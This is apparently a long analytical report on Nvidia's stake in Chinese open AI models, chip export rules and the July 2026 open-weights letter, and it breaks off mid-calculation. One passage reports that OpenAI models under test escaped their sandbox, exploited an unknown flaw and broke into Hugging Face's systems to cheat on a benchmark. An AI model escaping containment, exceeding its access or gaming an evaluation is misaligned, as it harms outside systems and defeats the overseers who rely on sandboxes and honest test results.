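Nvidia's sales figures for China depend on how sales are counted. Fortune (2025), counting by invoice address, put them at $2.8 billion for the quarter to July 2025. The same method gave $10.1 billion for Singapore, but Nvidia said these products almost always went elsewhere and that American companies had bought 99 percent of the controlled data center chips billed there.

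If customers in China had still accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue, as they did in fiscal 2025, they would have spent about $34 billion in the half-year to July 2026, almost three times the actual amount. Nvidia didn't lose the whole difference, because during a shortage it can use the same factory capacity to make chips for American customers. China is worth more to Nvidia as a future market, once supply has caught up with demand.

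### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, the controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who owned them. A Chinese lab that couldn't import a rack of Blackwell chips could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to BIS (2026), Treasury officials and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule.

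According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to anyone in the world who exports or passes on advanced AI chips. They need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. A license is also needed if the data center takes on such tenants later. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

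"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or 15,832 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek V3 had the same arithmetic speed and would total 32 million units, 2.7 times the limit. Without a license, a Chinese startup can still rent a few dozen servers abroad, but a lab can't rent enough to train a leading model. Splitting the work between sites doesn't help, because the threshold applies to the combined performance of linked data centers.

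The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American. Nvidia sells little directly to customers from those countries. Customers from all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $1.3 billion of its revenue in the quarter to July. More of the chips reach those countries through Taiwanese server makers, which bought $27.0 billion worth. If about a quarter of that went to end customers outside the United States and Europe, as Nvidia estimated for data center sales in fiscal 2026, the new rule would cover only part of some $6.5 billion. Two days after BIS released the text, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, up 12 percent with an extra week included, so it evidently expected no serious damage in the short run.

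The rule covers computing for Chinese companies but not the use of Chinese software. A Malaysian bank that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own servers isn't providing computing to Moonshot. But Moonshot would need a licensed data center to train the next Kimi on a large cluster abroad, or to serve it from there to many paying customers. Nvidia can therefore keep selling to users of Chinese models, but if the rule works, the labs will have fewer good models to offer them.

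### Who uses Chinese models outside China

The main attraction of Chinese open models is their price. In *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) listed prices per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4. A company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000, $15,000 or $870 respectively.

The same article named Cursor, the maker of an AI tool for programmers, among the American companies turning to Chinese models to save money. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Nvidia also used DeepSeek and Qwen models to produce training data for Nemotron. In late 2025, Singapore's national AI program built a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen.

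Aubakirova and colleagues used OpenRouter data for a broader measure and found that Chinese open models averaged about 13 percent of the platform's tokens over the year to late 2025, starting from about 1 percent and reaching nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's users aren't typical, so the share of all AI use in the United States must be a good deal lower. Nobody can measure that share directly, because a model's maker receives no usage data from downloaded copies, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers has no reason to announce it.

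Huang argued that more use of AI sells more Nvidia hardware, and in remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, he applied this to good models "wherever" they come from. Whether the use of Chinese models increases Nvidia's sales depends on which chips the users choose, and the labs can influence that choice through how they design their models.

### Nvidia or Huawei

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, on the same type of Nvidia chip that DeepSeek had used. Nvidia can no longer sell that chip to either lab. Their most likely Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line of AI chips.

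Chinese labs have moved to Huawei's Ascend chips more for inference than for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips for inference. That same month, DeepSeek said it had chosen the number format of its V3.1 model to suit the coming generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September, Huawei had software ready on the first day, as Nvidia usually does. Zhipu, the lab behind the GLM models, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. An image model is much smaller than a leading language model, but GLM-Image shows that training on Ascend is possible.

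On Nvidia's earnings call in May 2025, Huang argued that America wins when models like DeepSeek and Qwen run best on American infrastructure. He called China a springboard to success in the rest of the world. The worry is that Chinese labs that can't get Nvidia's chips would design their models around Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Because the models are free, they would spread to other countries, and companies in Brazil or Indonesia would find that they run best on Ascend. Nvidia would then lose customers in countries where it is allowed to sell, and CUDA would lose its position as the platform on which new models appear first.

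There are two difficulties with this. First, open weights let any chipmaker, including Nvidia, adapt a model to its chips. Nvidia's engineers helped get Kimi K3 running within days, and they could do the same for a model that Moonshot had built for Ascend. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also handle V3.1's number format, which scales numbers by powers of two. Second, Huawei has to make enough chips to export. American controls on chipmaking equipment limit its output, and Chinese customers want most of the chips it makes. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules.

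Still, adapting the software can't undo every choice a lab has made. Dylan Patel argues that TPUs run DeepSeek's model poorly because it was designed for Nvidia's Hopper chips. Nvidia's chips could one day have the same problem if a lab fits the size of its model's layers and the traffic between chips to Huawei's systems. Huang's scenario is possible, but for now the large majority of AI developers outside China have no Ascend chips.

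### Banning, sanctioning and restricting

The government could crack down on Chinese AI in at least three ways, and Nvidia's stake in each is different. People in the Washington debate of July 2026 often spoke of a crackdown as a single measure.

| Measure | Who would have to change their behavior | Likely effect on Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using Chinese models in the United States | American companies that run or host them | A small loss, partly offset by demand for American open models |
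| Sanctions on the makers | Companies that deal with a particular lab | Little at first; more if the lab turns to Huawei |
| Restriction on open weights in general | Every developer that publishes weights, Nvidia included | Potentially the largest loss |

If Chinese models were banned, American users of Kimi or Qwen would need alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their use leads to $100 of chip spending, $90 of it on Nvidia chips. After the ban, half of the work moves to American open models on the same mix of chips, 30 percent moves to closed labs that use Nvidia for half their computing, and the rest stops because the alternatives cost too much. Nvidia then receives $45 plus $15, a third less than before. If Chinese models accounted for a tenth of its American inference sales, which is probably too high, a ban would reduce those sales by about 3 percent. It could also bring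 Nemotron new users. The White House had reportedly considered a milder rule that would require companies using Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Few startups could meet those terms, though a large bank might.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and could sanction the labs that made them, Axios reported. He was referring to distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese rivals of. Huang told Axios that distillation was "fundamental to intelligence" and that the government should punish breaches of contract or privacy and leave the models alone.

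The effect of sanctions on users would depend on the type of sanction. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a license to sell it controlled technology. They may still download its models, and Nvidia ran Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in its own tests of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Full financial sanctions by the Treasury would bar Americans from doing business with a lab, and whether they could keep using weights they already had would be legally disputed. Nvidia would lose few direct sales, since it can hardly sell to these labs anyway, but it would lose the kind of pre-release cooperation it had with Moonshot's engineers on Kimi K3. A sanctioned lab would also have a strong reason to work with Huawei instead.

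A general restriction on open weights would also apply to American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. Many of Nvidia's smaller customers would lose the free models they build their products on, and closed labs that can design their own chips would gain market share. Nvidia warned investors in its July-quarter filing that any restriction on its ability to support other companies' models "could have a material impact" on its business. The restriction would do little about the Chinese models that started the debate, because labs in Beijing and Hangzhou could keep publishing them.

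American export law has little precedent for a restriction of this kind. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, controlled the export of model weights, but only for certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule's other provisions. The open letter that Huang shared opposed general restrictions, and *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) pointed out that the letter didn't mention China. Three days earlier, Huang had argued in his own name against a ban on Chinese models.

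### Nvidia's interest and American security policy

According to Morrison Foerster, the controls since 2022 have aimed to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing they need for frontier AI, both military and civilian. Nvidia would keep the profit on any chips it sold to Chinese labs, while the whole country would bear any harm to American security. Critics can therefore conclude, without assuming bad faith, that the company will underestimate the danger. Open models add to this conflict of interest, because a better model from Moonshot or DeepSeek is good for Nvidia's business, but many officials see it as a failure of the controls.

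Investigations have given the critics more to cite. The Associated Press reported that investigators suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, are investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the licenses behind them (MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*).

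Nvidia argues that the export controls defeat their own purpose. Huang has complained for years that they encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, and chief financial officer Colette Kress said in August 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy. Huang told Axios that companies can run a downloaded Chinese model in a closed environment where it cannot contact Beijing, and that outside researchers can inspect open models for weaknesses. A closed environment does keep data from leaking back to the model's maker. It offers less protection against a flaw hidden in the weights, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations, which researchers may not find even with full access.

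Beijing's refusal of the H200 is the best recent evidence in the argument over chip exports. Huang can argue that the controls taught China to do without Nvidia. His critics can reply that China wants its own chips whatever Washington permits, so selling it more American chips would only help its labs in the meantime. The critics' case seems stronger, because a country that depended on Nvidia in the way Huang hopes would have taken the chips when they were offered.

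Their case is weaker for Chinese models used in other countries. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology, and a hospital in São Paulo that runs Qwen on Nvidia servers is using American hardware without giving a Chinese lab any chips. The lab does gain a user, and OpenAI or Anthropic perhaps loses one. Nvidia supplies both sides, so it is a poor judge of whether this harms American security or only the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two companies are poor judges of it too.

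## July 2026: the letter and Huang's part in it

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on Thursday, July 16, and said the model rivaled OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Eight days later, Huang shared the open letter. By then chip shares had fallen, the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions, and people in Washington were talking about a ban on Chinese models.

### From Kimi K3 to talk of a ban

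The US State Department warned companies about Chinese models on July 8, according to the news site State of AI (unrelated to the OpenRouter study of that name), and congressional committees opened inquiries into companies that used them. Kimi K3 then came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and developers would soon be able to download it. Investors had the same fear as in January 2025, and Axios reported that the model's arrival helped fuel a sell-off of Nvidia and other chip stocks.

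Meanwhile, the Chinese government was presenting openness as its own cause. On July 17, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, considered this awkward for American companies about to make a similar appeal, and worse for Huang, who had once said that China would win the AI race.

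Around July 20, news outlets reported that parts of the Trump administration were looking for ways to restrict advanced Chinese open models in the United States. State of AI counted David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among the officials pushing concerns about the Chinese models, while Axios wrote a week later that he had publicly championed open-weight AI. Both accounts may be right, since he could support open models and still want American ones to lead.

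Bessent made his sanctions threat on Fox Business on July 21, and said Chinese models contained "watermarks" of American ones. The same week, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

An incident involving American closed models also alarmed lawmakers. During a test at OpenAI, some of the company's models escaped from their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to analyze the attack, but their security restrictions blocked the requests. It then ran Zhipu's open model GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The model analyzed more than 17,000 actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders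 Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

Members of Congress responded to the break-in by proposing a mandatory "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). No publisher of open weights could comply with such a law if it covered copies users had already downloaded.

### Huang's interview

Huang spoke to Axios a few hours after Bessent's remarks. He was in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening a new part of a plant that makes AI hardware for Nvidia. He called the Chinese models "excellent" and said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them.

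Huang's argument to investors was that "Free AI should be great for hardware." He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to be afraid, because open models would introduce people to AI and many of them would later pay for the convenience, reliability and better performance of a closed service. If he is right, Nvidia doesn't have to choose between its customers. But he gave no figures for how many users move from free models to paid ones, and companies that adopt Chinese models to save money are moving in the opposite direction.

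Huang also objected to limits on closed models. Anthropic was restricting access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Huang said everyone should be able to use it as a service. He wanted companies to make powerful models safe through testing and quick fixes. "Let Anthropic run," he said. This suggests that he wasn't only trying to help open models beat closed ones. His position suits Nvidia, which makes money when people run either kind of model, but it also fits a belief that wide use makes technology safer.

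### The letter, the weekend and the Monday after

On July 23, nearly 200 startups urged the White House not to crack down on open models. The letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organizations appeared the next day. State of AI reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promoted it hours before Huang did, but Huang's post drew far more attention, with over 11 million views by the afternoon. Huang wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

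The first list of signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see" the support for open models. Elon Musk wrote "Jensen is right", although his company SpaceX had not signed. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and SpaceX had signed by early August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the "most prominent holdout".

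On Monday, July 27, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published a reply to the letter, and Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies.

The Alliance develops and shares open tools for finding and repairing security flaws. Nvidia contributed models, data and NOOA, a software framework that makes the behavior of AI agents easier to test and trace. Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents look for bugs, debate whether each one is real and try to prove that an attacker could exploit it. Nvidia also used the launch to lobby policymakers, asking them to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warning them against blanket restrictions.

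Nvidia leads the Alliance. It later listed more than 120 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Intel. AMD, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the letter but are not on that list.

### Who led and who wrote

Accounts differed on who led the letter. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called it "Jensen Huang's letter", and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) also named Huang as its leader. Shepard gave Nvidia and Microsoft equal prominence. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" the letter. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), also put Microsoft in the lead and described the letter as a collection of positions that Microsoft and others had been preparing for nearly two years.

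Huang and Nvidia described their part in the letter differently over time. In July, Huang called it a letter that Nvidia had "signed". In a later post, Nvidia wrote that it had "joined more than 200 companies and organizations" in signing. On September 3, when Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, Huang wrote that he had "coauthored" the letter. The earlier wording suited an appeal from the whole industry, which is more persuasive in Washington if it doesn't look like one chipmaker's project. Being an author of the letter helped in September, when Huang was asking the developers who use Hugging Face to trust him with it.

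Microsoft did most of the visible organizing. It published the growing list of signatories, eventually closed it, and still has a contact form for the letter. Nvidia hosted a PDF with the first 25 names. Nadella also sounds more like an author of the letter in his post than Huang does in his. "Together with others across our industry, we are outlining a path," Nadella wrote, according to Cloud Wars.

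The letter's wording offers weak clues about its drafting. On July 16, Nadella had argued that companies were giving AI labs their know-how each time they corrected a model. He recommended that they keep control of their data and use software that lets them switch between AI providers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Microsoft sells such software. The letter contains a very similar passage about customers who fear becoming dependent on one provider or losing "the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". It also mentions "application layers" twice, a subject closer to Microsoft's business than to Nvidia's.

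Other passages are closer to Huang's own words. On July 21 he warned Axios about "one single source of failure", and the signatories warn of "single points of failure". He also defended distillation in that interview, as they do in the letter. Nvidia's announcement of the Alliance, published three days after the letter, ends in nearly the same way and includes the same sentence, "That future is worth building". The letter's main security argument ends with a reference to people who can "test and strengthen the models on which society relies", and the announcement refers to defenders who "test, verify and strengthen the systems on which society relies". Either Nvidia's writers worked on both texts or they borrowed from the letter once it was public.

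Most likely, Microsoft ran the campaign, people at both companies contributed to the text, and Huang became its public face. Neither company's copy of the letter names a drafter. It isn't publicly known who had the idea, when the work began, which company wrote which passage, or whether Huang wrote any of it himself.

### Whom the text helps

The letter is short and general. The signatories make the case for open weights on grounds of access, competition, customer control and security, and then tell policymakers what to do and what to avoid. Its main passages affect Nvidia in different ways:

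| Passage | Signatories it helps most | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations can run models on their own infrastructure | Dell, Palantir, IBM | Helps: more separate buyers of hardware |
| Government should expand access to computing for startups and researchers | Startups and their investors | Helps: much of the money would probably go to Nvidia's chips |
| Government should avoid "premature restrictions" on open models | Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face | Helps: protects Nemotron and customers who run open models |
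| Distillation is a legitimate technique | Smaller labs | Helps a little: Nvidia trains Nemotron partly on other models' outputs |
| Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | CrowdStrike, Hugging Face | Helps a little: security companies would run more models |
| Users need not pay "frontier-model prices" for every task | Replit, Perplexity, startups | Depends on how much more AI people use when it is cheap |
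| Everyday tasks should run on efficient, specialized models | Companies with much routine work | May hurt: smaller models need fewer chips |
| Customers should not depend on a single provider | Microsoft, ServiceNow, Box | May hurt if customers want the same freedom with chips |
| Open weights increase rivalry among makers of chips as well as models | Buyers of chips | Hurts |

The signatories come closest to asking for public money when they request more computing. Nvidia would be an obvious beneficiary, but the passage doesn't favor it over its competitors, since a government program could just as well pay for AMD chips or time on Google's TPUs.

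The advice to use efficient models for everyday work is harder to reconcile with the idea that the letter is a sales pitch for chips. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks on a frontier model, at 10 units of computing each, then moves 900 of them to a specialized model that needs one unit per task. Its computing use falls from 10,000 units to 1,900, and it would have to run more than five times as many tasks to return to the old level. The advice immediately saves money for a startup that pays by the token, but Nvidia gains from it only if demand responds as strongly as Huang expects.

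The passage on chips goes most directly against Nvidia's interest. In both companies' copies, the signatories say open weights create rivalry "across cloud chips, applications, and services". A comma is almost certainly missing after "cloud", because they are listing the layers of the industry. Open weights can help rival chipmakers, as AMD's work on Kimi K3 showed, and Nvidia would have had little reason to advertise this in a letter of its own. But the sentence did Nvidia almost no harm, since the signatories don't ask for any measure to increase competition in chips.

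### What the signatories left out

The signatories mention neither China nor Moonshot. They come closest when they warn that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". But they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models without making an exception for Chinese ones, and reporters immediately took this as a response to the threatened ban. Because the text doesn't mention China, companies with quite different views of Beijing could sign it, including Palantir, which works for the American military.

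The letter also left out export controls on chips. Access to China was worth far more to Nvidia than any grant program for startups, so a letter that served Nvidia's interests alone might well have included a request for it. But the omission is weak evidence that Nvidia didn't control the text. Most of the other signatories had no reason to fight for chip exports, and Nvidia had good reason to keep a politically unpopular request out of a letter that made a popular one.

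The letter also omits CUDA and the argument Huang had made to Axios three days earlier, that free AI is great for chips. He had meant that argument to calm investors, but it would have reminded people in Washington of Nvidia's commercial interest in open models.

State of AI pointed out that the policy proposals have large gaps. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but don't say how capable a model must be before its developer should hold it back, or which tests a model should pass before release. They expect outside researchers to find flaws, but don't suggest who should pay for the work. A more precise text would have been harder for so many companies to sign.

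### The first 25 signatories and the later ones

The first 25 already included a wide range of businesses. The later names filled in what was missing, above all rival chipmakers and closed labs. This selection compares the first list with the additions on Microsoft's copy of the letter, which had more than 270 names by August 3:

| Business | Among the first 25 | Added by August 3 |
|---|---|---|
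| Chips sold to others | Nvidia | AMD, Intel, SambaNova |
| Large clouds | Microsoft | Amazon, Google |
| Specialized AI clouds | None | CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius |
| Servers | Dell | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo |
| Mostly closed models | None | OpenAI, Google |
| Open models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection | Nous Research, EleutherAI |
| Products built on AI models | Box, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | Notion, Zendesk, Workday |
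| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | General Catalyst, ARK Invest |

Nvidia was the only company among the first 25 signatories whose main business was selling chips. Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Perplexity and Reflection, which also signed, belong to its Nemotron Coalition, and Nvidia had invested in at least three of them. But most of the first signatories had their own reasons to sign. Tom's Hardware noted that the model developers on the list already published weights, so a restriction would have hurt them directly. Startups were buying cheap models, and their investors wanted them to survive. Huxiu also found some double counting, since the American Innovators Network signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which set it up as a lobbying group in 2025.

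AMD's signature is the most informative of the later ones. If open weights mainly served to tie people to Nvidia's CUDA software, AMD would have had good reason not to sign. Its support suggests that the commercial benefit goes to sellers of AI hardware in general, as Axios had argued. Intel's and SambaNova's signatures support the same conclusion. Google and Amazon also design chips, but their signatures are harder to interpret because both companies rent out open and closed models and would probably make money either way.

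OpenAI is harder to fit into an explanation of the letter based on how each company earns its money. A ban on Chinese open models would remove cheap competitors, so OpenAI should have favored it or at least kept quiet. Yet on July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, was already telling journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suspected that OpenAI feared government interference more than Chinese competition. In June the government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing its next model. That experience might well lead OpenAI to oppose a new federal power to decide which models Americans can use.

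OpenAI may also have signed because the letter didn't oblige it to publish anything, and it continued to sell closed models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to be on both sides of the divide. His company backed open models, while some of its researchers had helped shape "Pacing the Frontier", a July 28 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked Washington for the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

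By then, companies that didn't sign risked criticism. Over the weekend, commentators accused Anthropic of wanting to protect its business, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) noted that even Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had signed. Some of the later companies probably joined mainly to avoid similar criticism. Their signatures are weaker evidence of their interests than those of the first 25, who signed before anyone knew how the letter would be received.

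Nvidia's rivals, several of its largest customers and hundreds of companies that sell no hardware also signed the letter, so Nvidia's signature needs no explanation specific to Nvidia. The amount of effort Huang put in does need explaining. He defended Chinese models by name before the letter was published, chose the letter for his first post on X, and started an alliance the following Monday. Even here, the contrast with Microsoft is smaller than it looks, because Nadella made a public case against dependence on AI labs a week before the letter, and his company, which makes its money in a different way, collected the signatures.

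### Security, competition and national independence

Huang also gave reasons that had nothing to do with chip sales. He had been saying for some time that open and closed models should coexist. In March 2026, after he appeared with the heads of Mistral, Perplexity and other AI companies, *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, by Nvidia vice president Briski, called a variety of models "essential". So he didn't invent the position in response to Kimi K3 or the fall in Nvidia's shares, but it wasn't necessarily independent of Nvidia's business, because the company was already spending heavily on Nemotron by then.

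Most of what Huang told Axios about policy concerned security. He dismissed the fear of a "backdoor" to Beijing, pointing to what outside researchers can find in an open model. He also said a world that relied on one model would be "much, much more vulnerable", because an attacker would need to defeat only that model.

The last argument is strong but limited. If every bank used the same model, a way to trick it would expose them all at once. But variety doesn't require open weights. Ten closed models from ten companies would also protect against a single flaw, and a thousand companies running slightly modified copies of Kimi K3 could all share one. The argument also applies to hardware, which makes it an awkward one for Huang, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips.

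The claim about outside researchers depends on a comparison with open-source software, where a programmer can read the code and see what each line does. The commentary on Huxiu pointed out that nobody can read billions of numerical weights in that way, so the signatories are really claiming that open models are safer because people can test them. Access to the weights allows more thorough tests than a paid service does. Researchers can look at a model's internal activity and repeat an experiment after the developer has withdrawn the model from sale, though they can still miss a hidden flaw.

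Hugging Face's experience supports the narrower claim that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off or restrict. It had to work quickly on attack logs containing material that closed models treated as dangerous, and it succeeded with a Chinese open model. A closed lab could have solved the same problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model. But that would take preparation and leave the defender dependent on the lab, which was awkward in this case because OpenAI's models had carried out the attack.

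Huang and the signatories want several companies to be able to build on and sell advanced AI, so that a few labs don't control it. Evidence from OpenRouter supports them on price, since hosts of open models compete much harder than sellers of closed ones. This wider competition would also weaken the buyers that can bargain with Nvidia or replace its chips with their own.

Huang's third reason was national independence, or "sovereignty". He wrote in his post that every country would build AI and that open models make this possible. A government that runs a model in its own data center doesn't have to worry that an American company will raise the price or that Washington will cut off access. The signatories apply the word mostly to the United States, writing of "American sovereignty and prosperity". The two uses conflict somewhat, because the more easily other countries can run AI on their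 own, the less influence the United States has over them through its closed labs. Nvidia can support both, since both kinds of independence require chips.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's answer on July 27. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He also agreed with much of the letter, writing that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses.

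He argues that a ban wouldn't address the threats that worry him most. The greatest is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. That threat doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that only its army ever sees. He also worries that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights may increase that danger, because nobody can monitor their use or recall them. But banning American companies from using them wouldn't help, since people planning such attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

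Amodei instead asked the government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese labs come within months of American ones with far fewer chips. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for the weaker models that startups and universities produce.

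Amodei thus gave top priority to the topic that the signatories had avoided. His proposal would let Americans keep downloading Kimi K3, but Nvidia would have to give up hope of selling advanced chips to its developer. His position also suits Anthropic. The Next Web argued that closed labs would gain from a crackdown on Chinese rivals. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow those rivals without an unpopular ban. Amodei wrote that protecting American AI companies from competition had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban that would have helped Anthropic is some evidence for this, though his long-held views on chips have always suited the company.

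The two sides were closer on distillation than they sounded. Amodei agreed with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial rules were the right response, and the signatories accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real problem. Neither side said exactly where legitimate training on another model's outputs ends and theft begins, the question Moonshot and the White House were arguing about.

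The main disagreement is about security. The signatories assume that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders gain from having it too. Amodei replied that broad access could just as easily help attackers more. Which side gains more depends largely on how long it takes to fix a weakness once someone finds it. Defenders can often fix a software flaw and update millions of computers within days, so having more people look for flaws probably helps. But Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case, for which he gave the American COVID-19 vaccine program as an example.

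The signatories' evidence comes almost entirely from computer security, and they don't mention biology. Huang's remark that restrictions on Mythos are pointless because "open models are available anyhow" is similarly limited. It is a fair point about abilities that open models already have, but it can't justify publishing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability, because the release itself would make that ability available.

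Amodei wanted each model tested before release to find out whether opening its weights would favor attackers, which he didn't claim to know in advance. The signatories also call for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and Nvidia's Alliance promises the same. Both sides therefore agree that testing is useful, but they differ on whether the law should require it and what should happen if a model fails. If a test misses a danger in a closed model, the company can restrict the service the next day, but it can't recall open weights that others have downloaded. That is a good reason to test open-weight models before release, but it doesn't do much to justify banning models that have passed.

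## August to December 2026: what Nvidia did after the letter

On August 11, eighteen days after Huang shared the letter, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the kind of model that the signatories had recommended for everyday work. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, about an eighteenth as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra uses. Nvidia also published NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that chooses which model should handle each step of a task.

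### A small model and a router

An AI agent works in many steps. If a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it makes a plan, fetches the latest code, reads some files, changes a few lines and runs the tests. The plan may need a very capable model, but most of the other steps don't. A developer using the Switchyard library lists the models she can use, open or closed, and decides how much quality, speed and cost matter to her. Switchyard then sends each request to one of those models, and she doesn't have to rewrite her application. Nvidia suggests sending the planning to a frontier model, such as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6, and the routine steps to Lightning.

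Nvidia published results from its own tests and from companies that had tried the router:

| Company | What it tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 145 agent tasks, with 7% of calls going to a frontier model | 74% lower cost, 6% lower accuracy |
| Nvidia | Internal benchmarks against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 alone | Cost cut to nearly a third, similar accuracy |
| Ramp | Its own software-engineering test | 58% lower cost, 33% less time, same performance |
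| Cognition | A coding agent used inside Nvidia | 28% lower average cost, slightly lower performance |
| Classmethod | Early internal tests | 27% lower cost, same quality |

Nvidia chose which results to publish, and the tests aren't comparable with one another. Still, the savings appear to vary a lot with the type of work. LangChain saved the most but gave up some accuracy.

Lightning is a modest model that Nvidia tuned for speed. On PinchBench, a test of agents, it reached 86 percent accuracy and finished 10,000 tasks 30 percent faster than Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B, which was about as accurate. Members of the Nemotron Coalition contributed test methods, inference software and datasets. Nvidia released a 16-bit version and one in its own four-bit format, with kernels for its Blackwell chips and the two generations before them. The model also runs on Nvidia's gaming cards and DGX Spark, a small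 desktop computer.

### What routing does to demand for chips

The router Nvidia gives away lets customers do the same work with less computing, which could reduce demand for its chips. The effect on Nvidia depends on how much computing the routine steps needed before, and on whose chips the frontier model was running.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls of equal length, all to a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, as Ultra does. If computing is roughly proportional to active parameters, that takes 55,000 units. Now suppose the router sends only 7 percent of the calls to the large model, as in LangChain's test, and the rest to Lightning. The large model then needs 3,850 units and Lightning 2,790, so total computing falls by 88 percent. If 90 percent of Lightning's work runs on Nvidia chips, the effect on Nvidia is:

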